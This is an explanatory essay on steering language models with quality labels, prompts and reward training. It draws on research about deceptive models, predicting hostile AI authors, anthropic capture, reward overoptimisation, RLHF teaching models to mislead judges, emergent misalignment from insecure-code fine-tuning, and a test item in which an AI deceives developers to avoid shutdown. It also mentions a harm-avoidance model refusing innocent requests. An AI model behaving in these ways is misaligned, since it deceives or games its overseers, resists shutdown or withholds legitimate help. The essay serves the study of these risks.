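Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source of a text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes experiments with artificial languages in which the researchers controlled the hidden source of each text. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the source from a short prompt, but they caught up when the prompt was longer. When labels usually give the source during training, learning to infer it from the text does less to improve a model's predictions.

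### Whether a label can capture goodness

Toxicity, code style and web domain are fairly easy to recognise. Gwern Branwen doubted that labels for general quality would work as well. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he described controlling a model's style by putting the author's name before each training text. He thought that training on rated texts and prompting with "5 stars" would probably not work, even with many megabytes of rated text, because goodness is too subtle compared with author or genre.

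His own attempt to use a reward instead didn't succeed either. After about 7,400 ratings, music from the reward-trained model won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons with music from the untuned one. He suspected he had too few ratings. Later he proposed trying quality labels after all, since they would be much simpler than reinforcement learning, but he still worried they might need a larger model or more ratings than a hobbyist had.

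*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this doubt so far. A language model graded documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then gave each document one of five labels from "low" to "high" and a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, labelling only the documents about mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 on eight tests, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the labels raised the score from 35.8 to 50.2.

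Most of the gain appears to come from the label in the prompt. In a related experiment on mathematics and code, a model trained with labels but tested without them did about as well as an ordinary model. With web addresses, by contrast, most of the improvement remained when the address was missing. The labelled and ordinary models could both use a prefix that Cui and colleagues selected from the same set, so the comparison also controls for the effect of having a label in the prompt.

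They also compared the five labels with written critiques. At test time, they put descriptions of high-quality work in the relevant subject, written by another language model, before the question. The table shows the averages for a model that was trained on 95 billion tokens and then trained further.

| Further training | Labels available for the prompt | Written descriptions available |
|---|---|---|
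| Documents alone | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| Documents with labels or critiques | 53.1 | 55.7 |

The first row gives unusually direct evidence about describing quality to a model with no special training for it. Written descriptions averaged 2.8 points higher than the labels, whose meaning such a model has had no particular chance to learn. Some of that gain may come from the descriptions making the task clearer. Training on documents with critiques added another 6.1 points, so a description works much better when the training data has established what it means.

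Labels have limits even when a model is trained on them. Cui and colleagues took a model already trained on 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell from 92.1 to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them, so labels reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. On text that other people had already selected carefully, labels raised the average score by about one or two points.

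These results weaken Branwen's doubt but don't settle it for poetry or music, because the tests have definite right answers. A grader can recognise a clear proof or a working program more reliably than a good tune.

### Using a label as a warning

A label can be useful even if nobody prompts with it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a warning tag through the harmful passages in a model's training text. At each step of generation, a program takes several possible continuations and uses the model to estimate how likely the tag is to come next after each one. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Prompting with a label uses p(x | label), whereas this method screens the text with the model's estimate of p(label | x).

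After harmless further training on mathematics, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests if the tags had been in its original training, and about 30% if they came in only during fine-tuning. The tags may account for only part of the difference, because Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful pages as educational ones and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. Those changes alone had cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. But training on only the safest pages raised it to 43.8%, which is some support for keeping bad text and marking it.

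### Variety and ordinary scores

One reason to prefer labels to RLHF is variety, since a label keeps every text above the threshold, while a strong tilt favours only the few with the highest reward. A label may work better for someone who wants ten different story ideas to choose from.

A label also lets the user ask for a good but ordinary score. Suppose one text in 1,000 gets the scorer's top label and deserves it, while one in 10,000 gets it by fooling the scorer. Then one in eleven texts with the top label is there because it fooled the scorer. If the second-best label covers 5% of texts, and every text that fools the scorer gets the top label, asking for the second-best label avoids those texts. Reward training would push the model towards the top score, including by fooling the scorer.

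Some of Korbak's team make a similar argument in a post with the same title as their paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They compare conditional training to choosing at random from the best few per cent of options, which gives no incentive to keep improving the score once it is good enough. They also say that conditional training doesn't typically make the model collapse onto a few outputs.

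Selecting good text can reduce diversity even without reinforcement learning. In the 2023 experiments, conditional training produced less diverse samples than ordinary training did. Filtering, which trains a model only on highly rated text, also reduced diversity, but by less. Neither method made diversity collapse. The models were small and the qualities simple, so the results don't show how much diversity would remain if the label described a more demanding quality.

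Conditional training is also harder, because the model has to learn what text of every quality looks like, even though the user wants only one kind. The post concedes that labelling the original training data would probably require more data than RLHF to produce a useful assistant.

### Asking for a payoff

The same method works for actions. A decision transformer is trained to predict records of behaviour, such as the moves in a game, with the total reward written at the start of each record. To choose an action, a program writes a high reward and the model predicts what comes next. Branwen says this performs quite well compared with more complicated kinds of reinforcement learning, though it sounds too simple to work.

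Conditioning can fail if someone asks for a reward that never occurred in training. The formula for conditioning divides by the probability of the score, which is then zero, so the data doesn't determine an answer. The model may extend the pattern sensibly, ignore the number or write something strange. In the earlier example of normally distributed quality, about one text in a million exceeds 4.75, so a model trained on a million texts and asked for a quality of 6 would have seen no examples of it. Using five fixed labels avoids unseen scores, but a label that is common overall may still be unseen in a particular context. For example, "high" may never have appeared on a solution to a problem as hard as the one in the prompt.

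A model asked for a high reward can also choose actions that earned it only by luck. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the records contain each action equally often. Every record with a reward of 2 contains the risky action, so a model asked for 2 always chooses it and gets an average reward of 0.2. Asking for 1 would have produced the safe action and five times the average reward.

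The prediction is correct, because people who received 2 did take the risk, but using it as advice is a mistake. Conditioning on the payoff selects both the action and the lucky outcome, but the program can choose only the action. One remedy is to label each action with the average payoff of similar actions in the data, which would be 1 for the safe action and 0.2 for the risky one.

Reward training avoids the mistake if it changes only the policy, meaning the probabilities of the actions. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each action's original probability by exp(average payoff / beta), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If beta is 0.3, the safe action's share rises from 50% to 93.5%. Tilting whole records, including outcomes, would in effect also change the odds of the gamble, which no policy can do. It would use the average of exp(payoff / beta), which gives great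 weight to rare large payoffs, and the risky action's share would be 73.9%.

The two calculations agree when a text has a fixed score, because the average of exp(R/beta) is then just exp(R/beta). Korbak and colleagues' experiments used programs to score the text itself, so chance didn't affect the scores. It could affect labels that each come from one person's rating. If everyone gives one answer 4 stars, while 40% of people give another 5 stars and the rest give it 1, a prompt for 5 stars always produces the second answer, although its average is only 2.6 stars. Conversations have the same problem, because the final rating depends partly on what the user happens to write next.

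## Safety advantages and dangers of prompting a predictor

Some researchers prefer prompting to tilting by a reward because they expect it to be safer in very capable models. Hubinger and colleagues call it the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from a language model. Their main example is AI safety research, where someone prompts the model for what capable human researchers would write. They also describe in detail how this could go wrong.

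### The case for prompting

Hubinger and colleagues worry about deceptive models, which have their own aim and perform well in training only so that developers will keep and use them. They think training is more likely to produce such a model when the intended aim is complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that understands the world perfectly, because the model still needs a rule for what counts as a preference. A model with a simple aim, such as making paperclips, could work out what its developers want to see without having that rule built into its aim. "Predict the next token" is about as simple as any rival aim, so a deceptive model has much less of an advantage over an honest one. Deception also requires a model to know about its own situation. This knowledge helps only slightly with prediction, but Hubinger and colleagues still expect that to be enough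 for a capable predictor to learn it eventually.

A predictor need not have any aims in the world. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) explains that conditioning ranks outcomes by how likely they are, while an optimiser ranks them by how well they meet an objective. If a prompt calls for a lot of paperclips, a predictor describes someone buying a lot of paperclips from a shop. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality, the tilt likewise made exceptional texts far more common than conditioning did.

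Another advantage is that people can read a prompt and choose what goes into it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine someone using answers from a simulated interview with Bill Gates to run a company. The simulated Gates might realise how his answers were being used, conclude that he was in a simulation and behave unpredictably. Someone writing a prompt can avoid such a situation, but RLHF might create one by accident, because nobody writes down the condition it imposes on the model.

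A prompt can also ask for a human author. Hubinger and colleagues consider text by humans, even very unusual ones, fairly safe. Predicting human authors limits the model to what some group of people could do, perhaps highly capable people working for five years in perfect conditions. The researchers hope that would be enough to help make the next generation of models safe. One drawback is that a model predicting a helpful human will claim to be human when a user asks. To avoid this, the model could predict a human pretending to be an AI, or a second model could rewrite its answers, but such strange conditions bring their own risks.

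### Whether predicting people makes a model like them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues against the hope that a model trained on human text will think roughly as people do. His reason is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product means factoring it. A predictor also has to work out in advance the results that scientists simply observed and wrote down, and foresee the mistakes that people make without trying. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a model solved it by thinking like one.

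Commenters largely accepted that prediction rewards ability beyond the human level, but several thought the argument claimed too much. One distinguished a task from the level of performance it requires. This commenter argued that people also predict what they will see, but only need to do it well enough to live ordinary lives, so it is unfair to compare that with near-perfect prediction of the internet. Another pointed out that a different task would be reason enough to expect different thinking, whether or not it was harder. Yudkowsky endorsed the modest reading that the difficulty of the training task doesn't stop at human ability.

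Most of the case for human authors still holds under the modest reading, because it depends on accurate predictions of human text, not on the predictor being humanlike. For example, the chess network Maia-2 predicted beginners' blunders even though it had most of the information needed to find the best move. But training measures accuracy only on ordinary text, so the case is weaker for unusual prompts that force the model to extrapolate.

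### When good text suggests an AI author

Prompting a predictor for human work gets harder as AI systems improve, because the same description of quality can come to select a machine's work instead. Hubinger and colleagues compare a request for "an exceptionally strong chess game" in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990, such a game would most likely have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022, a strong enough game would almost certainly have come from a computer.

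They also show a sample from text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3.5. Given the heading "The future of AI", the model wrote a bland article about unemployment and misuse that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." They infer that by then the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author. When they put "This article was written by" directly after the heading, the model supplied the name Sophia. Either the article's blandness or the byline's later position may have changed the prediction. The sample is weak evidence either way, because tuning may have trained the model to call itself an AI, and the same prompt gave different text when they tried it again.

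The health example shows when evidence of quality makes it more likely that the author is an AI system. Suppose the prompt contains several correct answers by the same author, and AI systems write 5% of all answers. The table gives the probability that this author is an AI system, first if AI systems are right 80% of the time, as in the original example, and then if they are right 97% of the time. Specialists are right 90% of the time in both cases.

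| Correct answers in the prompt | AI author, if AI systems are 80% accurate | AI author, if AI systems are 97% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 30% | 53% |
| 10 | 23% | 68% |
| 20 | 9% | 82% |

As long as specialists in a field are more accurate than AI systems, enough evidence of quality makes a human the more likely author. Once AI systems are more accurate, each further correct answer makes an AI author more likely. The chess comparison therefore applies to each field only once AI systems overtake people in it.

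The other cause is the growing amount of AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026. It used two AI detectors and corrected for their errors with labelled texts and pages from before 2022. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The estimated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

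This estimate doesn't measure the share of AI text in training data, because it includes pages that a human wrote and an AI edited, it counts pages rather than tokens, and developers choose which pages to use. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected ones. It was also less common on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites.

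Suppose AI systems' share of health answers rose from 5% to 24%, and the other authors' shares shrank in proportion. The probability that an answer headed "An expert-written answer" came from an AI system would rise from 14% to 50%. Answers after the heading would be correct 58.0% of the time, up from 42.2%, mainly because the heading would select more AI systems. The address of a medical college would be a safer and more accurate choice, provided that AI systems rarely published there.

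There is little evidence on whether current base models infer from a text's competence that an AI wrote it. *Represented but misread* found information about authorship in models' internal states, but its tests don't show whether that information affects what a model writes next. Researchers could test this by giving a base model increasingly competent text, reading its internal estimate of who wrote it, and seeing whether the continuation changes with that estimate.

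Predicting what a hostile AI would write is dangerous because the output might include plausible research designed to mislead its readers. Other AI-written text, such as a computer's chess game or a correct answer about headaches, can be harmless. Hubinger and colleagues think predicting a hostile AI could matter even if the predictor is no more capable than a person. A person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence would be a bad adviser, and hundreds of such people could be a serious threat. The training data doesn't need to contain examples of hostile AI, as long as the model can represent the possibility.

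### The argument from improbability

An impressive enough request could lead a model to a hostile AI even if the model considers such an AI very unlikely. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1% to a hidden hostile AI that can fake any observation, and 0.01% to humans producing the requested text. If the AI would be certain to produce that text, the probability that the text comes from the AI is

0.1% / (0.1% + 0.01%) = 91%

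Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if a prompt is less probable, according to the model, than the existence of a hostile AI, the model will probably predict what that AI would write.

Several modest requests can together make an AI the likely author. Suppose humans have a 1% chance of producing a year's worth of research overnight. If a prompt contains one such result, the probability that an AI wrote it is 9%. If someone puts the model's output into a new prompt and asks for another year of research, the chance that humans produced both drops to 0.01%, and the probability that an AI wrote them rises to 91%. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer separate requests that don't build on each other. The risk from separate requests still adds up, since at 9% each, about one in eleven results would come from an AI. But if the model is already sure whether hostile AIs exist, and only the user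 is unsure, all the requests will turn out the same way and making more of them adds no risk.

The weakest premise is that the AI would be certain to produce exactly the observation in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues reason that the AI might know what people would put in their prompts and arrange the world to match, but they add that the floor drops if this is less than certain. If the probability is 10%, the AI's share in the example falls from 91% to 50%. At 1% it falls to 9%, and at 0.1% to 1%.

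An AI that can fake anything still has to choose what to fake. If people might use any of a million incompatible prompts, such as different accounts of the same day, the AI can make only one of them true, so on average it has at most a one in a million chance of producing any particular one. Headings on separate web pages don't conflict like this, but the AI would still need a reason to write each page.

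Commenters debated this premise under Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), which proposes prompts about elaborate imaginary histories. One feared that the most likely explanation of a strange history would be an AI that had taken over and was staging events so that people would simulate it. Someone replied by asking why this should be more likely than humans happening to do something strange. The calculation depends on that comparison. A prompt containing a random twenty-digit number is extremely improbable, but about equally so for every author, so the number isn't evidence for an AI author. A full solution to a very hard research problem would be evidence for one, because humans could hardly ever write it and a superhuman AI could.

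The calculation also leaves out other explanations, such as a hoaxer who only claims to have the solution. If the model gives that explanation 1%, the hidden AI's share falls from 91% to 9%, and the likely result is a worthless paper. Hubinger and colleagues proposed guarding against hoaxes by adding observations, such as signed statements from researchers. If a hoaxer could get these only one time in a thousand, adding them would rule out most hoaxes but raise the hidden AI's share to 90%, because the AI is assumed to be able to fake them.

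The 0.1% adds further uncertainty because it is the model's estimate, not the user's. Hubinger and colleagues think this estimate could be quite high by the time anyone builds a very powerful predictor, if only because it would reflect uncertainty about what other laboratories had built.

Evidence of competence is also weak evidence of good intentions. Jermyn's basic prompt introduces Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, who would like to help. The model might be predicting a helpful researcher, a deceptive AI pretending to help, or an overconfident human. Adding 132 correct mathematical proofs to the prompt makes the overconfident human unlikely, but either of the other two could supply the proofs, so their relative probabilities hardly change. Jermyn suggests describing a world in which a hostile AI could easily seize power, to see whether Alice does so. This might catch an AI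 that seizes power openly, but he admits that it would miss one that nudged human culture towards its goals over a million years.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction can affect what it predicts. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, investors ask a model for next year's price of a share. If the model predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls. A model that took this effect into account might choose whichever prediction was most likely to come true once investors had heard it. It would then be steering the world towards predictable outcomes, which aren't generally good. For example, a person's death makes their future behaviour easier to predict.

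Training on old text doesn't settle whether a model will do this, because its predictions never influenced that text. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* reports that in preliminary tests GPT-3 seemed only to imitate how people usually react to GPT-3's output, which is much less worrying.

A description of quality can create a mild version of the problem even in a model that doesn't consider its own influence. Suppose half of published forecasts predict that a share price will fall and half predict that it will rise. Forecasts of a fall come true 90% of the time because they frighten investors, and forecasts of a rise come true 60% of the time. If the prompt says that the forecast proved correct, the model will predict a fall 60% of the time instead of 50%. The description selects forecasts partly for their power to cause what they predict. Describing an answer to the health question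 as correct doesn't have this effect, because the answer doesn't change the medical facts.

One remedy is to condition on nobody reading the forecast. People rarely ignore useful forecasts, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the readers commit to ignoring it if a random number generator gives a certain result. The prompter then conditions on that result. This still fails if other AI systems in the predicted world anticipate the forecast. Another remedy is to score the model only on text people have already written, so that taking account of its own influence never improves its score. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* notes that this rules out RLHF, and that the model may then do badly at predicting futures in which people use it.

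### Anthropic capture

A predictor might give some probability to its training data having come from a simulation. It would then have to consider what the people or AI systems running the simulation might do next. A future hostile AI could run many simulations of the predictor's situation to make a simulation seem likely, then influence the predictor's output by choosing what happens in them. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture.

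The risk depends on what the model learns about its "camera", the process that turns the world into training text. A model that learns to predict pages collected from the real web should not predict simulated ones, whereas one that allows for every process that might have produced its data would include simulations among them. Hubinger and colleagues think the second kind of model is probably simpler, which weakens their argument that an honest predictor is easy to train.

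A description of quality raises this risk when it would be more common in a simulation than in reality. An ordinary expert heading is about equally common in both, but an extraordinary stroke of luck might be more common in a simulation, because someone could have arranged it. Adding conditions doesn't help, since they could also be true in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues expect that the only real protection is to inspect how the model works internally.

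A commenter on Jermyn's post doubted that models would simulate whole worlds. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A language model that relied on similar shortcuts might never account for the possibility that its data came from a simulation.

### Remedies and their costs

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model asked for future research may predict the work of a hostile AI if such AIs are likely to exist by then. Asking is fairly safe if they are unlikely to exist, but in that case there was less danger to begin with. Prompting reduces the danger only if the prompt or the training data makes hostile authors less likely.

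Developers could train only on text from before capable AI systems existed. The model would then assign the hidden AI the probability that someone at that time would have given it, which is much lower. But the model would lack recent knowledge and have less text to learn from. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting a dataset now, large enough to train models well into the future.

The alternative is to train on everything and put an old date in the prompt. This works well for ordinary requests. A genuine date label of 2015 on the health page would almost rule out an AI author, but it would also exclude later medical findings. The method works less well for imaginary histories. If a prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020 and the training data includes text from 2022, that text is evidence that no such war took place, so the model may treat the prompt as fiction or as a sign of manipulation.

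**Filtering out AI text.** A model that had read about AI systems but never seen their writing might learn that its camera never records AI text. This would require a filter that catches nearly all AI text. Suppose 24% of pages contain AI text, and a filter removes 90% of those pages and 5% of the rest. About 3% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text, enough to teach the model that AI authors exist. Detection is also much less reliable in some languages. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in a benchmark covering several non-English languages. Even a perfect filter would not help if an AI had persuaded people to write particular things.

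A prompt could make an AI author unlikely by describing a world where AI has made little progress. In Jermyn's example, humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in 2000, spends 2% of its income on alignment, and publishes a textbook with the solution in the year 4000. Hubinger and colleagues consider a long slump in AI research, a disaster that destroys chip factories, and a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive.

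These conditions reduce the chance that someone will build a hostile AI later, but they can't remove one that already exists. The conditions are also improbable. Adding one with a 1% chance of being true reduces the human probability in the earlier calculation from 0.01% to 0.0001%. If a hidden AI would fake that condition too, its share rises from 91% to 99.9%.

A predictor might produce text as a hostile AI would write it. To reduce this risk, a prompt could describe a world in which developers build AI systems by some safe method, so that any AI author is probably harmless. Hubinger and colleagues consider this useful mainly as a backup, because the person writing the prompt would have to know of such a method. Users could also accept that the author might be hostile and read only proofs that a computer can check, but few useful texts can take that form, and the checking program might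 have flaws.

The earlier advice not to ask for more than a model can deliver applies here too, because a more demanding request makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI. For a health question, or any other task that people already do well, modest requests avoid most of this problem, but they leave the model's most advanced abilities unused. Hubinger and colleagues accept that prompting stops being safe at some level of ability, and that developers will then need other methods.

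### Training text about AI systems

If prompts for good work increasingly lead a base model to predict text written by an AI, it matters how the model expects an AI to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can change this expectation. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news reports and science fiction, which made up about 1% of their training data. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes decisions and behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

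The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (for example, deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down). The invented documents covered situations like those in the first column of the table, but not those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
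|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The harmful effect is less clear than the beneficial one. The researchers presented the actions in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. The scores of 45% and 51% are close to 50%, and the documents about bad behaviour made no difference in the second column. The drop to 9% is much more convincing, especially since a similar drop occurred in situations that the documents didn't cover.

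Some of the benefit lasted after all four models received the same further training on instructions and human preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

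The experiment suggests leaving AI authors in the training data and adding examples of good ones, a remedy that Hubinger and colleagues didn't have. It also suggests that adding good examples helps more than removing text about AI, which is different from removing text by AI. But the prompts stated that the model was an AI, so the results don't show whether a request for excellent work would make a base model predict an AI author. The models were also small and each situation needed only a single choice, so the results don't show how a more capable model would behave on a long task, where a hostile author would have more chances to mislead.

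## Whether a model trained on reward still predicts an author

The case for careful prompting depends on the model being a predictor, but most language models in use have also been trained on rewards. Such a model might still predict an author, with the description of that author built into its weights instead of typed into a prompt. Or it might have become an agent that picks whatever text will score well. Hubinger and colleagues call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain.

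A predictor and an agent could write the same text during training and behave differently afterwards. Developers can choose a reward that makes a predictor imitate a safe author, much as they would choose a prompt, but there is no reason to expect that conditioning an agent differently would change its goals. If RLHF still produces a predictor, developers who want some other kind of system would get a prediction of that system, and the prediction's safety properties might be quite different from the system's own.

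The tilting formula gives the ideal probability of each text, and a model could match those probabilities on the training prompts whether or not it still predicts an author. Hubinger and colleagues think a KL penalty helps keep the model predicting an author, because the ideal result is then a Bayesian update of the base model. But a penalty measured on training prompts does little to constrain the model's behavior on very different ones.

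### Two ways a predictor could become an agent

A model trained on reward might stop predicting an author partway through training. If developers reward a base model for helpful replies, at first it predicts a very helpful agent, using the same machinery it uses to predict anyone with goals and plans. But it no longer has to predict everyone, so training could discard most of the prediction and keep only the part that searches for good actions. That search would then choose the model's outputs directly.

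The other way depends on which model fits the training task most simply. A model doesn't have to store a prompt, because the user supplies it each time. But its weights have to encode a condition learned from rewards, and a very particular kind of helpful assistant may take a lot of information to specify. A deceptive agent with a simple aim of its own wouldn't need to store the condition, so training may favour it. Once the task includes a complicated condition, the simplicity of predicting the next token is no longer a reason to expect training to produce a predictor.

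Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is much more likely to hold if the route training takes affects the final model, because RLHF starts from a model that probably is a predictor. In that case, developers could mix ordinary prediction into the training, or penalise KL divergence, to make the model keep its general ability to predict.

### The condition that a reward leaves open

Even if the trained model is a predictor, developers may not know which author it predicts. A reward for helpfulness could select "a very helpful AI" or "an AI pretending to be helpful". As long as the two write the same replies, they get the same reward, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the base model assigns the helpful AI ten times the probability of the pretender, the ratio stays ten to one however long this training continues. It changes only if training includes situations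 where the two act differently and the reward reflects the difference.

Some rewards correspond to an obvious condition. Maximising a reward of 1 for pictures containing a cat, and 0 for others, amounts to conditioning on a cat being in the picture. A reward for how beautiful people find a picture is harder to translate into a condition. The model might condition on a more beautiful world, on the tastes of one rater, or on a flatterer seeking that rater's approval.

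Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some yes-or-no property, and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. If judges give one reply a 90% chance of being honest and another a 30% chance, the rewards are −0.11 and −1.20. With beta at 1, the tilt triples the first reply's probability relative to the second, as if a judge had accepted replies at random with those probabilities. With beta at 0.5, the ratio is multiplied by nine, as if two independent judges had to accept each reply. If developers can't get such estimates, they can at least set a maximum reward, which limits how far the tilt moves the model. The proposal makes clear what event the model is conditioned on, but an author skilled at faking honesty would also look honest to the judges.

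### When the reward measures the wrong thing

A reward is usually a measurable proxy for what developers want. Suppose a judge of answers to the health question gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to most wrong ones, but gives 3 to a wrong answer that cites an invented medical study. The base model produces such an answer one time in 1,000.

| Beta | Average reward | Correct answers | Answers with an invented study |
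|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.44 | 43.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 66.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 76.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 12.7% | 87.0% |

As the tilt gets stronger, the average reward keeps rising, but correctness rises and then collapses, which researchers call overoptimisation. Shlegeris cited 2022 experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues. According to Hubinger and colleagues, an explicit KL penalty in those experiments raised the training score reached at a given KL divergence but not the true quality. Stopping the training early worked about as well.

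Whether a KL penalty can work even in theory depends on how common large errors in the reward are. If true quality and the reward's error are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, a tilt with beta at 1 raises the average reward by two points, one of which comes from higher true quality. A stronger tilt raises true quality further.

The outcome is very different if errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Suppose one text in a million scores at least 1,000 points too high, one in a trillion scores at least a million points too high, and so on. A model that writes one of the one-in-a-trillion texts once in every 100,000 attempts raises its average reward by at least ten points. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.00015 nats, and the rest of its texts are no better than before. With rarer texts, it could gain the same ten points with less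 divergence. No value of beta makes the penalty large enough to prevent this, and Z in the tilting formula is infinite. With real texts the reward has a maximum, but one enormous error can have the same effect at ordinary values of beta. Capping the reward helps, as it did with the adversarial sentence in LawrenceC's example.

The effect of training on reward also depends on what the judge can see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined that result. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer,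 and the judge never saw the story. When the original setup was rerun for the post, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

The reviewers then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only one of the settings and didn't repeat the tests with human judges. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their result shows that a judge without the story can reward only what sounds right. The expert heading has a similar problem, because it records a claim but not whether the claim is true.

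Prompting has its own kind of error, which comes from the base model's inaccurate estimates of what authors do. Suppose the model estimates that promoters put the expert heading on 1% of their answers, when the true figure is 10%. Its answers under the heading are then correct 65.0% of the time instead of 42.2%, so a worse prediction gives better answers. If it instead overestimates laypeople's use of the heading tenfold, correctness falls to 41.4%. Such errors can raise or lower correctness. Reward training selects for the ones that raise a score, but using a single prompt does not. Prompting loses some of this advantage when people try hundreds of prompts and keep whichever scores best on a flawed measure.

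### Loss of variety and calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. An ideal predictor is calibrated, but even a perfect tilt can make it miscalibrated. Suppose a base model accurately gives one answer a probability of 70% and the only alternative 30%. Reward training doesn't reveal which answer is right on a new question, so the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. With beta at 0.2, the trained model gives the first answer 94.5% of the time, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time. In this ideal case, someone who knew beta could still recover the 70%.

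A tilt also reduces variety by making low-reward texts rarer, but it should preserve variety among equally good ones. If a story could begin in ten equally likely and equally good ways, each should keep its 10% share. In practice, models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one approach and stop producing others that may be just as good. Researchers call this mode collapse. Hubinger and colleagues mention a model trained to avoid harm that refuses even innocent requests.

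They explain this by the direction of the KL divergence. Ordinary training would heavily penalise a model for dropping nine of the ten openings, because people write all of them. Reward training depends mainly on whether people approve of what the model does write. Using only one opening gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the base model. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.23 points of reward. Reinforcement learning also scores the model's own samples, so an opening that has disappeared can no longer be reinforced. Hubinger and colleagues don't consider mode collapse dangerous in itself, but they think a model that departs from the ideal tilt in this way may also depart from it in more worrying ways.

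Marks and colleagues found a different kind of miscalibration. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the side that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

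This result looks like a tilt applied to the whole conversation, including the coin flip. But developers train only the assistant's replies, so an exact change to the policy for those replies should have left the user's coin fair. The result is evidence against the strict view that the trained model simply predicts what each speaker would write. It doesn't show that the model pursues reward, because the model gets no reward for predicting a coin flip in the user's message.

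### What narrow training selects

Researchers have looked for more direct evidence by training models on one kind of bad behaviour and checking what else changes. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a tuned model from OpenAI, to answer programming requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to 47.4%. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

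The author formula may explain this. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 99% to a careful assistant, 0.9% to a careless one and 0.1% to a malicious one, and these assistants write insecure code 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. After five insecure programs, the model gives the malicious assistant a probability of 96%. A malicious assistant also gives bad medical advice, so the change spreads beyond code.

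A control experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this account. They kept the same insecure programs but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this data showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. If careful, careless and malicious assistants would all comply with such requests equally often, the code gives no evidence about which one wrote it.

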